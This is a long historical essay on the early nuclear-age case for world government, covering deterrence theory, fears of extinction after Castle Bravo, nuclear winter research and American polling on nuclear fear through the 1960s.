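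Brodie argued that retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attack. A good chance of it, or even the belief in one, would be enough: "The prediction is more important than the fact." Superior numbers would also matter less than before. If 2,000 bombs can destroy a country's economy, a state with 6,000 is hardly better off than a rival with 2,000. Until then, Brodie wrote, the main purpose of the military had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

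He didn't think that the bomb made war impossible. Ordinary war was dreadful enough in the 1930s to deter any sensible government, yet it hadn't prevented war. He wanted the United States to take steps to ensure it could still hit back after an attack, and he worried about reckless rulers and about a state that secretly held the only bombs. Frederick Dunn, who wrote the introduction to the Yale study, saw that this last danger was a serious problem for disarmament. The more completely a treaty abolishes the bomb, the more a government gains by hiding a few. Russell's authority would partly avoid this problem by keeping bombs of its own. But bombs can arrive within hours, and Dunn doubted that an international body would decide in time to help the victim.

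Brodie's argument shows that the third premise doesn't follow from the history of earlier wars. States can stay armed and sovereign for a long time without fighting each other if each can hurt the other badly enough. People still disagree about whether deterrence kept the peace after 1945. But whatever the cause, the great powers have stayed armed and sovereign for more than eighty years without a nuclear war, so such a war wasn't inevitable on anything like the timescale Urey had in mind. This objection doesn't rely only on hindsight, since Brodie published his reasons in 1946.

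### The reply that deterrence must work every time

The one-worlders had a good answer to Brodie, which was that deterrence could not be allowed to fail even once. John Strachey, a British Labour politician and former war minister, gave a late version of this argument in a lecture in California in January 1961. In *The British Attitude to Deterrence*, Strachey (1961) argued that the arms race could postpone nuclear war by making it unlikely in any given year, but that this was only "a stay of execution". He also couldn't imagine a world of states that were both completely disarmed and completely sovereign, so he felt driven towards some kind of world authority, even if it lost him the sympathy of all practical men. He cited the American strategist Herman Kahn, who had written that many people who had thought about the problem had reached the same conclusion.

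In his reply, Strachey defends the word "eventually" but gives up the deadline. If deterrence can hold for decades, there may still be a strong case for a world authority, but not for accepting almost any sacrifice to create one by 1950. Strachey accepted this and called for a long search. Meanwhile, he wanted both sides to scrap their most vulnerable missiles, which tempted the enemy to strike first, and to rely on weapons that could survive an attack. Brodie had hoped in 1946 to turn an immediate crisis into a long-term problem, so the two men's positions were by then fairly close.

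A world government would also have to work every time. Einstein wanted no member to be free to leave, and he admitted that this created a risk of civil war. Such a war might be fought for control of the world's only atomic bombs. Russell expected revolts to be brief, but that would require the authority's own soldiers to stay loyal. These risks do not prove that a world government would be more dangerous than deterrence, but its supporters usually considered how deterrence might fail while assuming that a world government would work as intended.

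Another weakness of the one-worlders' deadline was the assumption that agreement would be easier before other states had the bomb. Brodie suspected the opposite. He thought countries like the Soviet Union and France had little reason to accept controls until they could start as equals of the United States. His view fits both the failure of the Baruch Plan, while America had a monopoly, and the test ban of 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, although Stalin's death in 1953 may explain some of the difference.

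### Why the movement faded

Support for world government was once much broader than it now seems. According to Common Dreams, more than 50,000 Americans had joined the United World Federalists before the end of the 1940s, and Einstein chaired its first advisory board. Four Oak Ridge scientists wrote to 154 prominent people, mainly American and British, to ask whether nations should set up a world government at once or let the United Nations grow into one, and more than a hundred replied. Even Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, wrote in 1948 that "We must work for World Government."

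In the same passage Teller called opposing Russia America's "present necessary task". It was difficult to do this while working for a world government, which needed both the United States and the Soviet Union to join. In 1945 Einstein had proposed that the two countries found it together with Britain. By 1947 he was discussing how to begin without Russia, and four leading Soviet scientists publicly accused him of helping American capitalists to dominate the world. A union of every country outside the Soviet bloc would have looked very much like an alliance against it. After the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the blockade of Berlin in 1948, many Americans wanted such an alliance, which they got in 1949 with NATO.

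Inkstick blames the loss of support for world government on the Cold War and the Red Scare, the hunt for communists in American public life. The two are hard to separate, because anybody who proposed to hand American sovereignty to a body that included the Soviet Union could be accused of disloyalty. This must have frightened some supporters away. But the idea would probably have lost most of its supporters even without persecution, because it depended on an agreement that neither government wanted.

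The argument must have lost force when its deadline passed. By the end of August 1949 the Soviet Union had the bomb and there was no world authority. People who had accepted the whole argument should have concluded that it was now too late, but most Americans seem to have got used to living with two nuclear powers. Russell kept arguing for world government, and his 1961 book has a chapter on why people dislike it. Strachey admitted the same year that the idea seemed "wholly Utopian" both to ordinary people and to those in authority. Russell himself had used the word "Utopian" for it in August 1945.

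## What was feared: ruined cities, the end of civilisation or extinction

Supporters of the one-world argument assumed that a war with many atomic bombs would destroy civilisation, but they used much the same language for three very different disasters. The mildest is mass death, in which a war kills millions or hundreds of millions of people but governments and industry survive in much of the world, as they did in 1945. In a collapse, large-scale organised society is lost but some people survive. Extinction is the death of every human being.

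Parfit argued in 1984 that the gap between collapse and extinction matters by asking readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable. In 1954 one percent of the world's population was about 27 million people, probably more than were alive when people built the first cities.

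Mass death would be one of the worst events in history, but it might make little difference to the year 5000. A collapse would matter that far ahead only if the survivors never recovered, or if they built a much worse society. Researchers now speak of existential risk, which in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) includes both extinction and a collapse that people never recover from. A warning that humanity's whole future was at stake had to be about one of these. Taken literally, Russell's 1945 comparison with the Dark Ages describes only a delay, since the Dark Ages ended.

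### Castle Bravo

In *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, the philosopher and historian Émile Torres (2023) argues that almost nobody connected nuclear weapons with human extinction before March 1954, but that people did so constantly afterwards. Until then, in Torres's account, people saw the atomic bomb as a much more powerful weapon for states to use against each other. In 1946, an army lieutenant told an Ohio newspaper that he didn't know what the next war would be like, but that soldiers would be using spears in the one after it. He was predicting a collapse, but he assumed that humanity would survive it.

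Torres thinks the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll changed this. Engineers expected the bomb to yield about 6 megatons (the energy of 6 million tons of TNT), but it yielded about 15. Most of the lithium in its fuel was of a kind they had assumed would hardly react, and it reacted strongly.

The fireball grew more than three miles wide and lifted about ten million tons of pulverised coral, which came down as white radioactive flakes over some 7,000 square miles of ocean. The flakes fell on the twenty-three crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the area the Americans had thought dangerous. One of the men compared the flakes to sleet. By evening the crew had headaches and were vomiting. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

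Before Bravo, people who lived a few miles from a likely target could expect to survive an attack on it. In 1955 American civil defence officials told the public that the wind could carry deadly fallout nearly 200 miles. Scientists found traces of fallout from the test in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and Europe, and Torres thinks this did more than anything else to suggest that a war could kill everyone. However, sensitive instruments can detect far less radioactivity than it takes to hurt anybody. Bravo showed that fallout could kill people hundreds of miles away and that some of it went around the world, but not that a war would leave a lethal amount everywhere.

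Russell's language changed sharply that year. In a book published some months after the test, he wrote of "the extermination of mankind" and weighed it against the million million years he thought people might otherwise have. On 23 December he read his essay "Man's Peril" on BBC radio to six or seven million listeners. He told them that using many hydrogen bombs would bring "universal death", quick for a lucky minority and slow for everybody else.

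### Earlier warnings of extinction

Torres's claim that no one worried in 1945 that splitting the atom could extinguish humanity is too strong. In his article that August, Russell reported that people working on the bomb had been afraid it might destroy "the whole planet". They feared a laboratory accident rather than a war, and the test in New Mexico had already ended that fear. But by February 1946, Harrison (1946) was writing in a Washington newspaper, in *Infant atomic age at crossroads*, that mankind had an instrument that could, "at least theoretically", destroy every trace of plant life and more. A year later, Edward Teller wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one could imagine an atomic war with greatly improved weapons endangering "the survival of man". Sagan (1983) quotes this passage at the start of *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*.

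The best counter-examples come from early 1950, just after Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. On 12 February, Einstein warned on television that if the project succeeded, radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere, and therefore the annihilation of all life on Earth, would become technically possible. Two weeks later, four physicists and chemists discussed the weapon on NBC radio (transcript in *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb*, Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). Hans Bethe said that neutrons from hydrogen bombs would turn some of the air's nitrogen into radioactive carbon, which lasts for thousands of years, and that enough bombs might make life impossible. Szilard replied that this would take a very large number of bombs and that there was an easier way to achieve the same result.

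Szilard's method was to build the bomb with an element that becomes strongly radioactive when it absorbs neutrons. If the product lasted about five years, it would drift around the world and settle everywhere as dust. He had calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be enough to kill everyone. Harrison Brown, who chaired the discussion, asked whether any nation would really do this. Szilard said he didn't know, but that a country losing a war could threaten it and nobody would dare ignore the threat.

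Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that other physicists, who knew just as much, reacted with astonishment or distaste. They pointed out that nobody knew how much continued radiation would kill a person, that winds don't blow steadily in one direction, and that a cloud spread over a continent would be too thin to do much harm. The magazine compared the alarmists to Chicken Little and predicted that no bomb would threaten life across a whole continent for a long time, if ever.

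The critics were right about the winds and the dilution, but they were too confident about the quantities. Fusing 500 tons of heavy hydrogen releases at least 10,000 megatons, which must have sounded absurd in 1950. By 1960 the American arsenal had about twice that explosive power, although no country is known to have stockpiled the kind of bomb Szilard described.

So the idea of extinction by nuclear war was public at least four years before Bravo, and several of the world's most famous physicists had put their names to it. A weaker version of Torres's thesis is still defensible, that Bravo made the idea harder to dismiss. In 1950 a national magazine could treat it as hysteria, and Szilard's version required a bomb designed for the purpose. After Bravo, people had seen an ordinary hydrogen bomb accidentally poison an area the size of a small country. Torres read the archives but didn't count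 articles, and a count might show a more gradual change.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Russell's broadcast brought him a great many letters. Encouraged by one from the physicist Max Born, he wrote to Einstein to propose a joint statement by eminent scientists. Einstein died in April 1955. Russell heard the news from the pilot on a flight to Paris, and at his hotel he found a letter from Einstein agreeing to sign.

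Russell released the statement in London on 9 July. The other signatories were the physicists Born, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Cecil Powell, Joseph Rotblat and Hideki Yukawa, the geneticist Hermann Muller and the chemist Linus Pauling. McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* records that all eleven except Infeld and Rotblat had Nobel prizes. The first release left out Born's name by mistake.

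*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), reproduced by Pugwash, separates the possible disasters more clearly than Russell had ten years earlier. It calls the loss of great cities "one of the minor disasters" and says the world might recover in a few centuries if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died. But the signatories feared fallout, and they wrote that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race".

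That is a weaker claim than Russell had made on the radio, where he said that such a war was "quite likely" to do so. The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), in another published copy, has the still weaker wording "might possibly". Russell also told his listeners that engineers could now make a bomb 25,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but the manifesto gives the figure as 2,500. The lower figure is closer to the power of the largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one in 1961, which was about 3,300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

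The signatories also admitted that no expert would call the worst results certain and that nobody knew how far lethal fallout might spread. It would therefore be unfair to describe the manifesto as a prediction that a war would kill everyone, although the phrase "universal death" appears twice and makes these caveats easy to miss.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto is less careful in its passage about experts. It says that "the men who know most are the most gloomy" and that, as far as the signatories had found, politics did not affect the experts' views. But in 1950 Time had found well-informed physicists who disagreed, and Teller, who knew more about hydrogen bombs than any of the eleven signatories, wanted more of these bombs. Russell was collecting signatures for a warning, so he was bound to hear mostly from people who were worried.

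The remedy was close to the one Russell had proposed in 1945. A ban on hydrogen bombs would not be enough, because both sides would resume making them as soon as war began, so governments had to give up war itself and accept "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". Joliot-Curie, a communist, wanted to specify that mankind should renounce war as a means of settling differences between states, which left room for revolutions. Muller insisted that any reduction of armaments be balanced and cover all weapons.

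### Anders and Jaspers

In 1956 the German philosopher Günther Anders divided history into three periods, as Torres recounts. In the first, all human beings were mortal. The second began with the Nazi death camps, where officials murdered people by an industrial process, and in it all human beings were killable. The third began with hydrogen bombs, which made humankind as a whole killable. Anders also proposed a new calendar starting in 1945, and in 1958 he wrote that he was living in "the Year 13 of the Calamity". The calendar doesn't quite fit the three periods, because it starts at Hiroshima, years before the hydrogen bombs.

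Anders's claim is about what people are able to do, so decades of peace can't refute it. If a few governments can kill everyone, humanity's survival depends on their decisions every day, even if they never come close to doing it. That would change the human condition permanently, unless people forgot how to make the weapons. But the claim requires that the weapons could kill everyone, a premise Anders took from the physicists.

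The philosopher Karl Jaspers wrote in 1958 that either all mankind would physically perish or there would be "a change in the moral-political condition of man". Like "one world or none", this has the weakness of allowing only two outcomes. Nearly seventy years later, mankind has not perished, and its moral and political condition does not seem to have changed in the way Jaspers meant, although he set no date for either outcome.

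### What the arsenals could do

In 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, which could not have ended civilisation. The Allies had burned more than sixty Japanese cities in 1945 before the atomic bombings, and Japan still had a government that was able to surrender. By 1955 the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had about 200. By 1963 they had roughly 28,000 and 4,000.

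The manifesto dealt with far more powerful arsenals, but it was partly wrong about fallout. It described particles rising into the upper air and sinking slowly to cover the Earth in deadly dust. Sagan explains that slow fallout is the less dangerous kind. Big explosions push their debris into the stratosphere, the calm layer above the weather, where it typically stays for about a year while most of its radioactivity decays. By the sevenfold rule of thumb, fallout is roughly 50,000 times weaker after a year than after an hour. The debris that kills people comes down within hours or days, so it lands mostly downwind of the targets.

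According to Sagan, about 450 rads (units of absorbed radiation) received in a short time will kill a healthy adult even with excellent medical care. After a war, with hardly any care available, 350 or fewer might be lethal. He estimated that in a 10,000-megaton war, people outdoors would receive a lethal dose across more than 30 percent of the land in the northern middle latitudes. After a war half that size, people far from the targets might receive somewhat over 100 rads, spread over a longer time. Most people can survive that dose, but it would weaken their resistance to disease and harm most babies exposed to it early in pregnancy.

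Fallout on this scale could kill hundreds of millions of people, including many in countries that took no part in the war. Much of the Northern Hemisphere's population and nearly all of the Southern's would still survive. A war around 1960 might have been worse, because American bombs then were very large and had more total explosive power than both superpowers' arsenals in 1983. Even so, these doses seem unlikely to kill everyone in New Zealand and Patagonia.

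### Nuclear winter

Fires from a nuclear war could also kill people far away, by a process that none of the early campaigners knew about. The flash from an explosion ignites anything flammable for miles around, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If enough of a city burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and carries the smoke upward.

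The effect of the smoke depends on how high it rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks. But black soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so it can keep rising until it reaches the stratosphere, where there is no rain and it can stay for years. It spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, which cools the ground below. The cooling begins within weeks and is worst two or three years after the war, according to Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. Harvests fail because of frost, weak light and lack of rain, and even slight cooling can be enough to cause this. The eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora in 1815 lowered the average global temperature by about 1°C, and the next year Europe and North America had hard frosts in summer.

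Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), including Sagan, quantified this in *Nuclear winter*, using models built to study volcanoes. They found that in many scenarios for a war of several thousand megatons, light could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Their most surprising result was that 100 megatons might be enough to cause a nuclear winter if all of it exploded over cities. In Sagan's version of that case, a thousand fairly small weapons burn the centres of a hundred cities, using less than 1 percent of the world's arsenals.

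According to Sagan, hundreds of megatons of bomb tests had not already cooled the Earth because governments spread the tests over many years and held them in deserts, on coral islands and on tundra, where there was little to burn. This also explains why scientists could watch nuclear explosions for almost forty years without noticing the danger.

Sagan and his colleagues thought that extinction was possible. A summary of the 1983 paper in NASA's archive, listed under Turco and colleagues, goes as far as expecting that many species, "including humans, may not survive" a war of more than 5,000 megatons. But their model followed smoke only up and down, and ignored winds that would carry it sideways and bring in warmer air from the oceans. Sagan put the correction for this at about 30 percent. Larger studies later in the 1980s dropped the most extreme temperatures but still found catastrophic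 cooling, as Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

The best-known recent estimate of the deaths comes from a 2022 study by the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues. They ran a climate model with different amounts of soot, used the results to estimate harvests and fish catches, and calculated how many people each country could feed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the study's figures of over 2 billion possible deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States.

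In the larger war, 4,400 weapons explode over cities and send 150 million tons of soot into the stratosphere. About 360 million people die in the explosions. World crop production falls by around 90 percent in the third and fourth years, and by the end of the second year there is no food for about 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the calculation. Famine therefore kills far more people than the explosions, and most of the deaths occur in countries that were not attacked.

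These numbers assume that countries stop trading food altogether, which makes them worse. They also assume that farmers give people half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each government distributes food to save as many lives as it can. Otherwise, more people would starve. About a billion people would still have enough to eat. Australia does best because it grows a lot of wheat and the cooling does its crops little harm. Even this estimate, among the most pessimistic of recent ones, describes unprecedented mass death and quite possibly collapse, but not extinction.

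### The dispute over soot

Scientists agree fairly well about what would happen if a huge amount of soot reached the stratosphere, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put it there. A team at Los Alamos led by Jon Reisner calculated in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would produce much less soot than others had assumed, and that less of it would reach the stratosphere.

Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. In the 1980s Teller, by then at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer", though he argued that the effects were too uncertain to predict rather than that there would be none. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal has affected their judgement. It may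 have, but many of the scientists on the other side wanted governments to cut their arsenals, so they had a motive to find that a war would be a disaster for everyone, and we can't work out how well a modern city burns from either side's motives.

The evidence on that question is poor. Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further, as the theory predicts. But they produced at most about a million tons of stratospheric smoke, only a small part of which was soot. No one knows how much of a concrete city would burn once the blast had turned it to rubble.

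The US Congress requested the National Academies' independent review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee did no modelling of its own and left out fallout. It examined each stage from explosions to famine and found large gaps in knowledge throughout, with the biggest around fires and soot and around how people would behave. Uncertainty accumulates from stage to stage because each calculation starts from the doubtful result of the one before. The committee also thought that many earlier studies had assumed too many weapons. It expected states to use about half of their arsenals, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the Russian–American war in the 2022 study.

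The committee did not estimate deaths, and its findings do not rule out a famine that kills billions. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027. For now, it seems that a full-scale war would probably cause serious cooling and widespread hunger, though the number of deaths is uncertain by billions. Extinction looks unlikely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause it directly but would leave people much less able to cope with anything else that went wrong. Torres calls the fear of total extinction overblown but accepts that Russell and Einstein were right to worry given the science of their day, and sees a possible lesson here for warnings about AI.

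The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 was right that a war could kill enormous numbers of people in countries far from the fighting, but for the wrong reason. Sagan put the rough threshold for severe cooling from smoke at a few hundred explosions over cities. The United States alone had several times that many weapons in 1955, so if his threshold is about right, the danger already existed when Russell read out the manifesto, nearly thirty years before anyone calculated it.

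## How public fear of nuclear war rose and faded

The scientists and philosophers wanted ordinary people to be frightened, because frightened voters might make governments change course. American pollsters began asking about the bomb within months of Hiroshima, so there is some evidence of how well this worked. In the usual account, fear grew through the 1950s, peaked during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and collapsed after the test ban treaty of 1963. This account fits the films, magazine articles and protest marches of the time fairly well but fits the polls less well, partly because the pollsters were asking about different things.

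Pollsters asked how likely a war was, how much people worried about it, and which of the country's problems was the most important. The answers don't always change together. A family living on an earthquake fault may expect an earthquake but hardly ever think about it. Someone else may think nuclear war very unlikely but still call it the country's biggest problem because it would be so terrible. The psychologist Fiske (1986) reviewed more than fifty studies going back to 1945 in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. The typical American in these studies thought a nuclear war would destroy everything but was not very likely, seldom worried about it, and did nothing about it.

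### Awareness without worry

Two months after the Second World War ended, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether "we can develop a way to protect ourselves from atomic bombs" if other countries used them. Lyons reports in *The Gallup Brain* that 53 percent said yes and 22 percent said no. At that point most people did not accept the scientists' claim that there was no defence.

Researchers asked much more detailed questions in the summer of 1946, before and after the American bomb tests at Bikini. Eberhart (1947) described the results in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine of the scientists' movement. Ninety-eight percent of the public had heard of the bomb, and almost all of them were impressed by its power. Only 2 percent thought other countries would never be able to make one. But half said they were not at all worried, many others said they worried very little,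 and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

Of the people who weren't worried about the bomb, only about one in seven said this was because there was no real threat. Most of the others said that they were busy, that worrying would do no good, or that it was someone else's job. One person said, "I let the government worry about it." A man who was earning a dollar a bushel picking apples said the bomb could come because he had everything he needed.

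Eberhart's results suggest that the million dollars Einstein's committee wanted for educating the public would have achieved less than the committee hoped. Many people already believed that other countries would soon have the bomb, yet opposed United Nations control because they thought it would give the secret away. Some had also worked out for themselves a rough version of Brodie's argument that fear of retaliation would prevent a war, and found it comforting.

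In January 1951, during the Korean War, Gallup asked people how safe they would feel in their own community in an "atomic war". Forty-two percent said safe and 50 percent said not safe. The unsafe share was 56 percent in towns of 10,000 people or more and 44 percent in smaller places, which makes sense if people expected the bombs to fall on cities. The question didn't measure whether they expected an attack at all. Gallup also asked repeatedly about the chance of another world war within five years, and Smith (2003) prints the results in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*. The share expecting one peaked at 76 percent in March 1951.

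The gap between expecting a war and worrying about it was widest in 1954. In July, four months after the Castle Bravo test, 59 percent told Gallup that there was much danger of a world war. That summer the Harvard sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed a poll of 6,500 Americans, and The Harvard Crimson reported that only 8 percent were "worried most" about war and other world problems. An overwhelming majority worried only about their own affairs. The 8 percent doesn't measure how many people feared war, because someone who feared it could still worry more about a sick child. But it does suggest that the danger of a world war took up little of people's attention, even though most said they believed in it.

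### From 64 percent to 16 percent

In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer writes that 64 percent of Americans in 1959 listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem, and that the share had fallen to 16 percent by 1965. *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud*, a Wisconsin Historical Society exhibition, gives the same percentages but dates the second to 1964.

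The two numbers probably come from different questions, which matters more than the exact year. Boyer's footnote cites two books for them, a collection of Gallup polls and a 1971 study, *Hopes and Fears of the American People*, by Albert Cantril and Charles Roll. Cantril's father, Hadley, had run surveys in fourteen countries around 1960. According to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Cantril (1965)*, these included an open question about people's fears for their country's future. If the 64 percent comes from a question like that, it measures what people feared, while the 16 percent measures what they thought most pressing that month.

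Gallup's regular question about the most important problem facing the country gives another reason for doubt. In November 1962, just after the Cuban crisis, 62 percent of the answers named Cuba (31 percent), the threat of war or the Cold War in general (21 percent), Russia (7 percent) or war with Russia (3 percent). It would be odd if even more people had named war in 1959, a fairly quiet year.

Smith's table of answers to this one question allows a fairer comparison. Foreign affairs of every kind made up an average of about 56 percent of the answers in 1960 and about 30 percent in 1964. Vietnam brought the share back above 50 percent for most of 1965. But nuclear war had almost disappeared from the answers by the end of the decade. Boyer reports that in 1969, when Gallup let people name two or three problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent the danger of nuclear war.

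Even in 1959 people must have been thinking of more than war, since parents could fear fallout in milk without expecting a Russian attack. That August the Saturday Evening Post began a two-part feature called "Fallout: The Silent Killer", after scientists had found radioactive strontium from bomb tests in wheat and milk. The same month, the share of Americans who expected a world war within five years fell to 19 percent, the lowest in Gallup's series.

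### Surveys during the Cuban crisis

In September 1961, after a summer of confrontation over Berlin, 53 percent of those polled expected a world war within five years. Around that time, Gallup asked whether fears of nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook or plans, and 30 percent spoke of a general dread. Because the question presupposed such fears, it may have led people to report more dread than they ordinarily felt.

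A better source is an unplanned follow-up study by the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago. In March 1962, NORC interviewed people in four Illinois communities about their happiness and mental health. After the public learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba that October, it sent interviewers back to two of the communities with many of the same questions. They spoke to 547 people between 27 October and 4 November.

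During the Cuban missile crisis, the share of people who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week rose to 65 percent, from 27 percent in the spring. Only about 35 percent counted as very worried, and the share who had thought about death fell from 37 to 29 percent. People also thought less about money, health and getting ahead. Fewer had felt pleased or excited about anything, yet the share who called themselves very happy rose from 23 to 28 percent. About one in nine had changed their activities because of the crisis, and only 4 percent had done anything to improve their safety.

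*In the Shadows of the Bomb* (Caplovitz, 1963) describes one mother who bought supplies for her basement after her children came home from school with a list of what to stock. She was unusual, and among men aged 25 to 49, the share who had trouble sleeping rose only from 33 to 39 percent.

Caplovitz also found that much of the worry about Cuba came from people who were already anxious. In October, 46 percent of those who worried a lot about the crisis had several symptoms such as headaches or a racing heart, compared with 39 percent of the others. In March, before anyone was worrying about missiles in Cuba, the figures for the same two groups had been 48 and 35 percent. Without the March survey, the October difference would have looked like an effect of the crisis.

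The study has serious weaknesses, and Caplovitz admitted them. Interviews began the day before the Soviet government agreed to withdraw the missiles. Only 76 took place in the first two days, so most people were describing a frightening week after it had ended well. March is a poor baseline for October, since the seasons affect moods. Two Midwestern towns may also differ from the rest of America. Students at the University of Michigan told other researchers that they felt numb and helpless, and a Harvard professor remembered undergraduates who were "literally scared for their lives". Smith concludes that the public did not panic, which seems right for these towns, but nobody has national figures for the worst days.

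National polls taken afterwards show that people calmed down quickly. In April 1963, 24 percent expected a world war within five years, less than half the figure of September 1961, and only 5 percent expected one within a year. But many still doubted they would survive one. When Gallup asked people a few months after the crisis to rate their chances of living through an all-out nuclear war, 52 percent said poor and 5 percent said very good.

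### Why the protest stopped

Boyer's evidence for apathy after 1963 comes mostly from activists, writers and editors. The largest protest group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), had drawn thousands to Madison Square Garden in 1960 and run an advertisement in which the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowned at a little girl. By July 1966, disarmament was ninth on its board's agenda, behind a long list of items about Vietnam. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only twenty-five came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded.

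Most Americans had never joined anything like this. Women Strike for Peace, one of the biggest efforts, brought out 50,000 women in sixty cities, fewer than one American woman in a thousand. In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) draws on more than 500 surveys to argue that the general public pays attention to nuclear weapons in short bursts. He also thinks that political leaders usually mistake the views of a small, politically active group for everyone else's. Much of the change Boyer describes took place within that small group.

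Boyer is puzzled that the protest faded while the weapons were becoming more dangerous. The United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. Engineers learned to put many separately aimed warheads on a single missile. The two superpowers had roughly 32,000 nuclear weapons in 1963 and more than 50,000 by 1980, although the Soviet Union accounted for all of the increase.

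The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, offered one popular explanation. He thought that people facing nuclear annihilation deaden their feelings to carry on, which he called psychic numbing. Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and the arms industry. Boyer replies that both causes were present throughout the period, so neither can explain why protest rose in the late 1950s, fell after 1963 and rose again around 1980. He offers five explanations of his own, which can also be tested against the dates.

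He begins with the public's belief that the risk had diminished, which he thinks was partly reasonable because relations with the Soviet Union had improved. Gallup's figures support this, but they show that most of the change in expectations came before the governments agreed on the treaty in July 1963. The change also didn't last. By June 1965 the share who expected a world war within five years was back up to 34 percent, and in March 1966, 21 percent expected one within a year, four times as many as in April 1963. The nuclear protest movement did not revive with these fears, so a feeling of safety can't explain why it stayed quiet in the later 1960s.

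The Vietnam War explains that silence much better, since it was bringing draft notices and daily casualties while nuclear war was only a possibility. However, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, was already complaining in January 1964 that the public had lost interest, a year before the major escalation in Vietnam. Boyer adds that the new student radicals had turned away from the subject because they found SANE stuffy and, surprisingly to him, trusted the clever managers in Washington to be too rational to let a nuclear war happen.

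The explanation that best fits the timing is that the danger became less immediate. Until 1963 Americans could watch mushroom clouds on television, and in 1955 radioactive rain had fallen on Chicago. After that year's test ban treaty, the superpowers tested underground, which left no mushroom clouds to film and much less radioactive contamination in milk. Fallout from testing had been a real hazard, and the treaty removed most of it, so people who had feared the tests rather than war had good reason to relax.

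Boyer's other two explanations are weaker. He thinks hopes for cheap nuclear power distracted people from nuclear weapons, but President Eisenhower launched his Atoms for Peace programme in 1953, and fear grew for the next decade. He also blames the reassuring theory of deterrence, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained it to the public in 1967, three years after the protest had ended. Both ideas may have helped to keep people calm, but the first came too early and the second too late to have calmed them initially.

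Boyer writes that there was little objective basis for complacency, but he relies too much on the size of the arsenals. Their growth doesn't prove that people were wrong to worry less, because the danger depends on how likely a war is as well as how bad it would be. By 1963 each side could already destroy the other's main cities, and a second bomb on a city kills far fewer people than the first. If the chance of war fell by half after the Cuban missile crisis, the overall danger may well have fallen too, despite the extra weapons. Neither Boyer nor anyone he cites shows that the chance fell by that much.

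### The Doomsday Clock

In June 1947 the Bulletin's editors put a clock on the magazine's cover to express the danger. Its hands stood at seven minutes to midnight, and midnight represented catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose seven minutes mainly because it looked good. Rabinowitch decided when to move the hands until he died in 1973, and a board of experts has decided since.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Americans expecting a world war within five years |
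|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 3 | 76% |
| October 1953 | 2 | 56% |
| August 1959 | 2 | 19% |
| September 1961 | 7 | 53% |
| April 1963 | 7 | 24% |
| June 1965 | 12 | 34% |

The editors and the public weren't responding to the same things. Rabinowitch set the Doomsday Clock to two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, and left it there for more than six years while the public's expectation of war fell by about two thirds. He moved it back to seven minutes in 1960, and over the next two years the public became much more pessimistic.

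The Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis, which ended before the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists could react. In 1963 the editors moved the hands back to twelve minutes because of the test ban. The Bulletin's usual defence is that the clock reflects long-term trends rather than passing crises. Those trends are reasonable to measure, but if most of the danger comes in a few bad weeks, a clock that leaves out those weeks will not reflect most of the danger.

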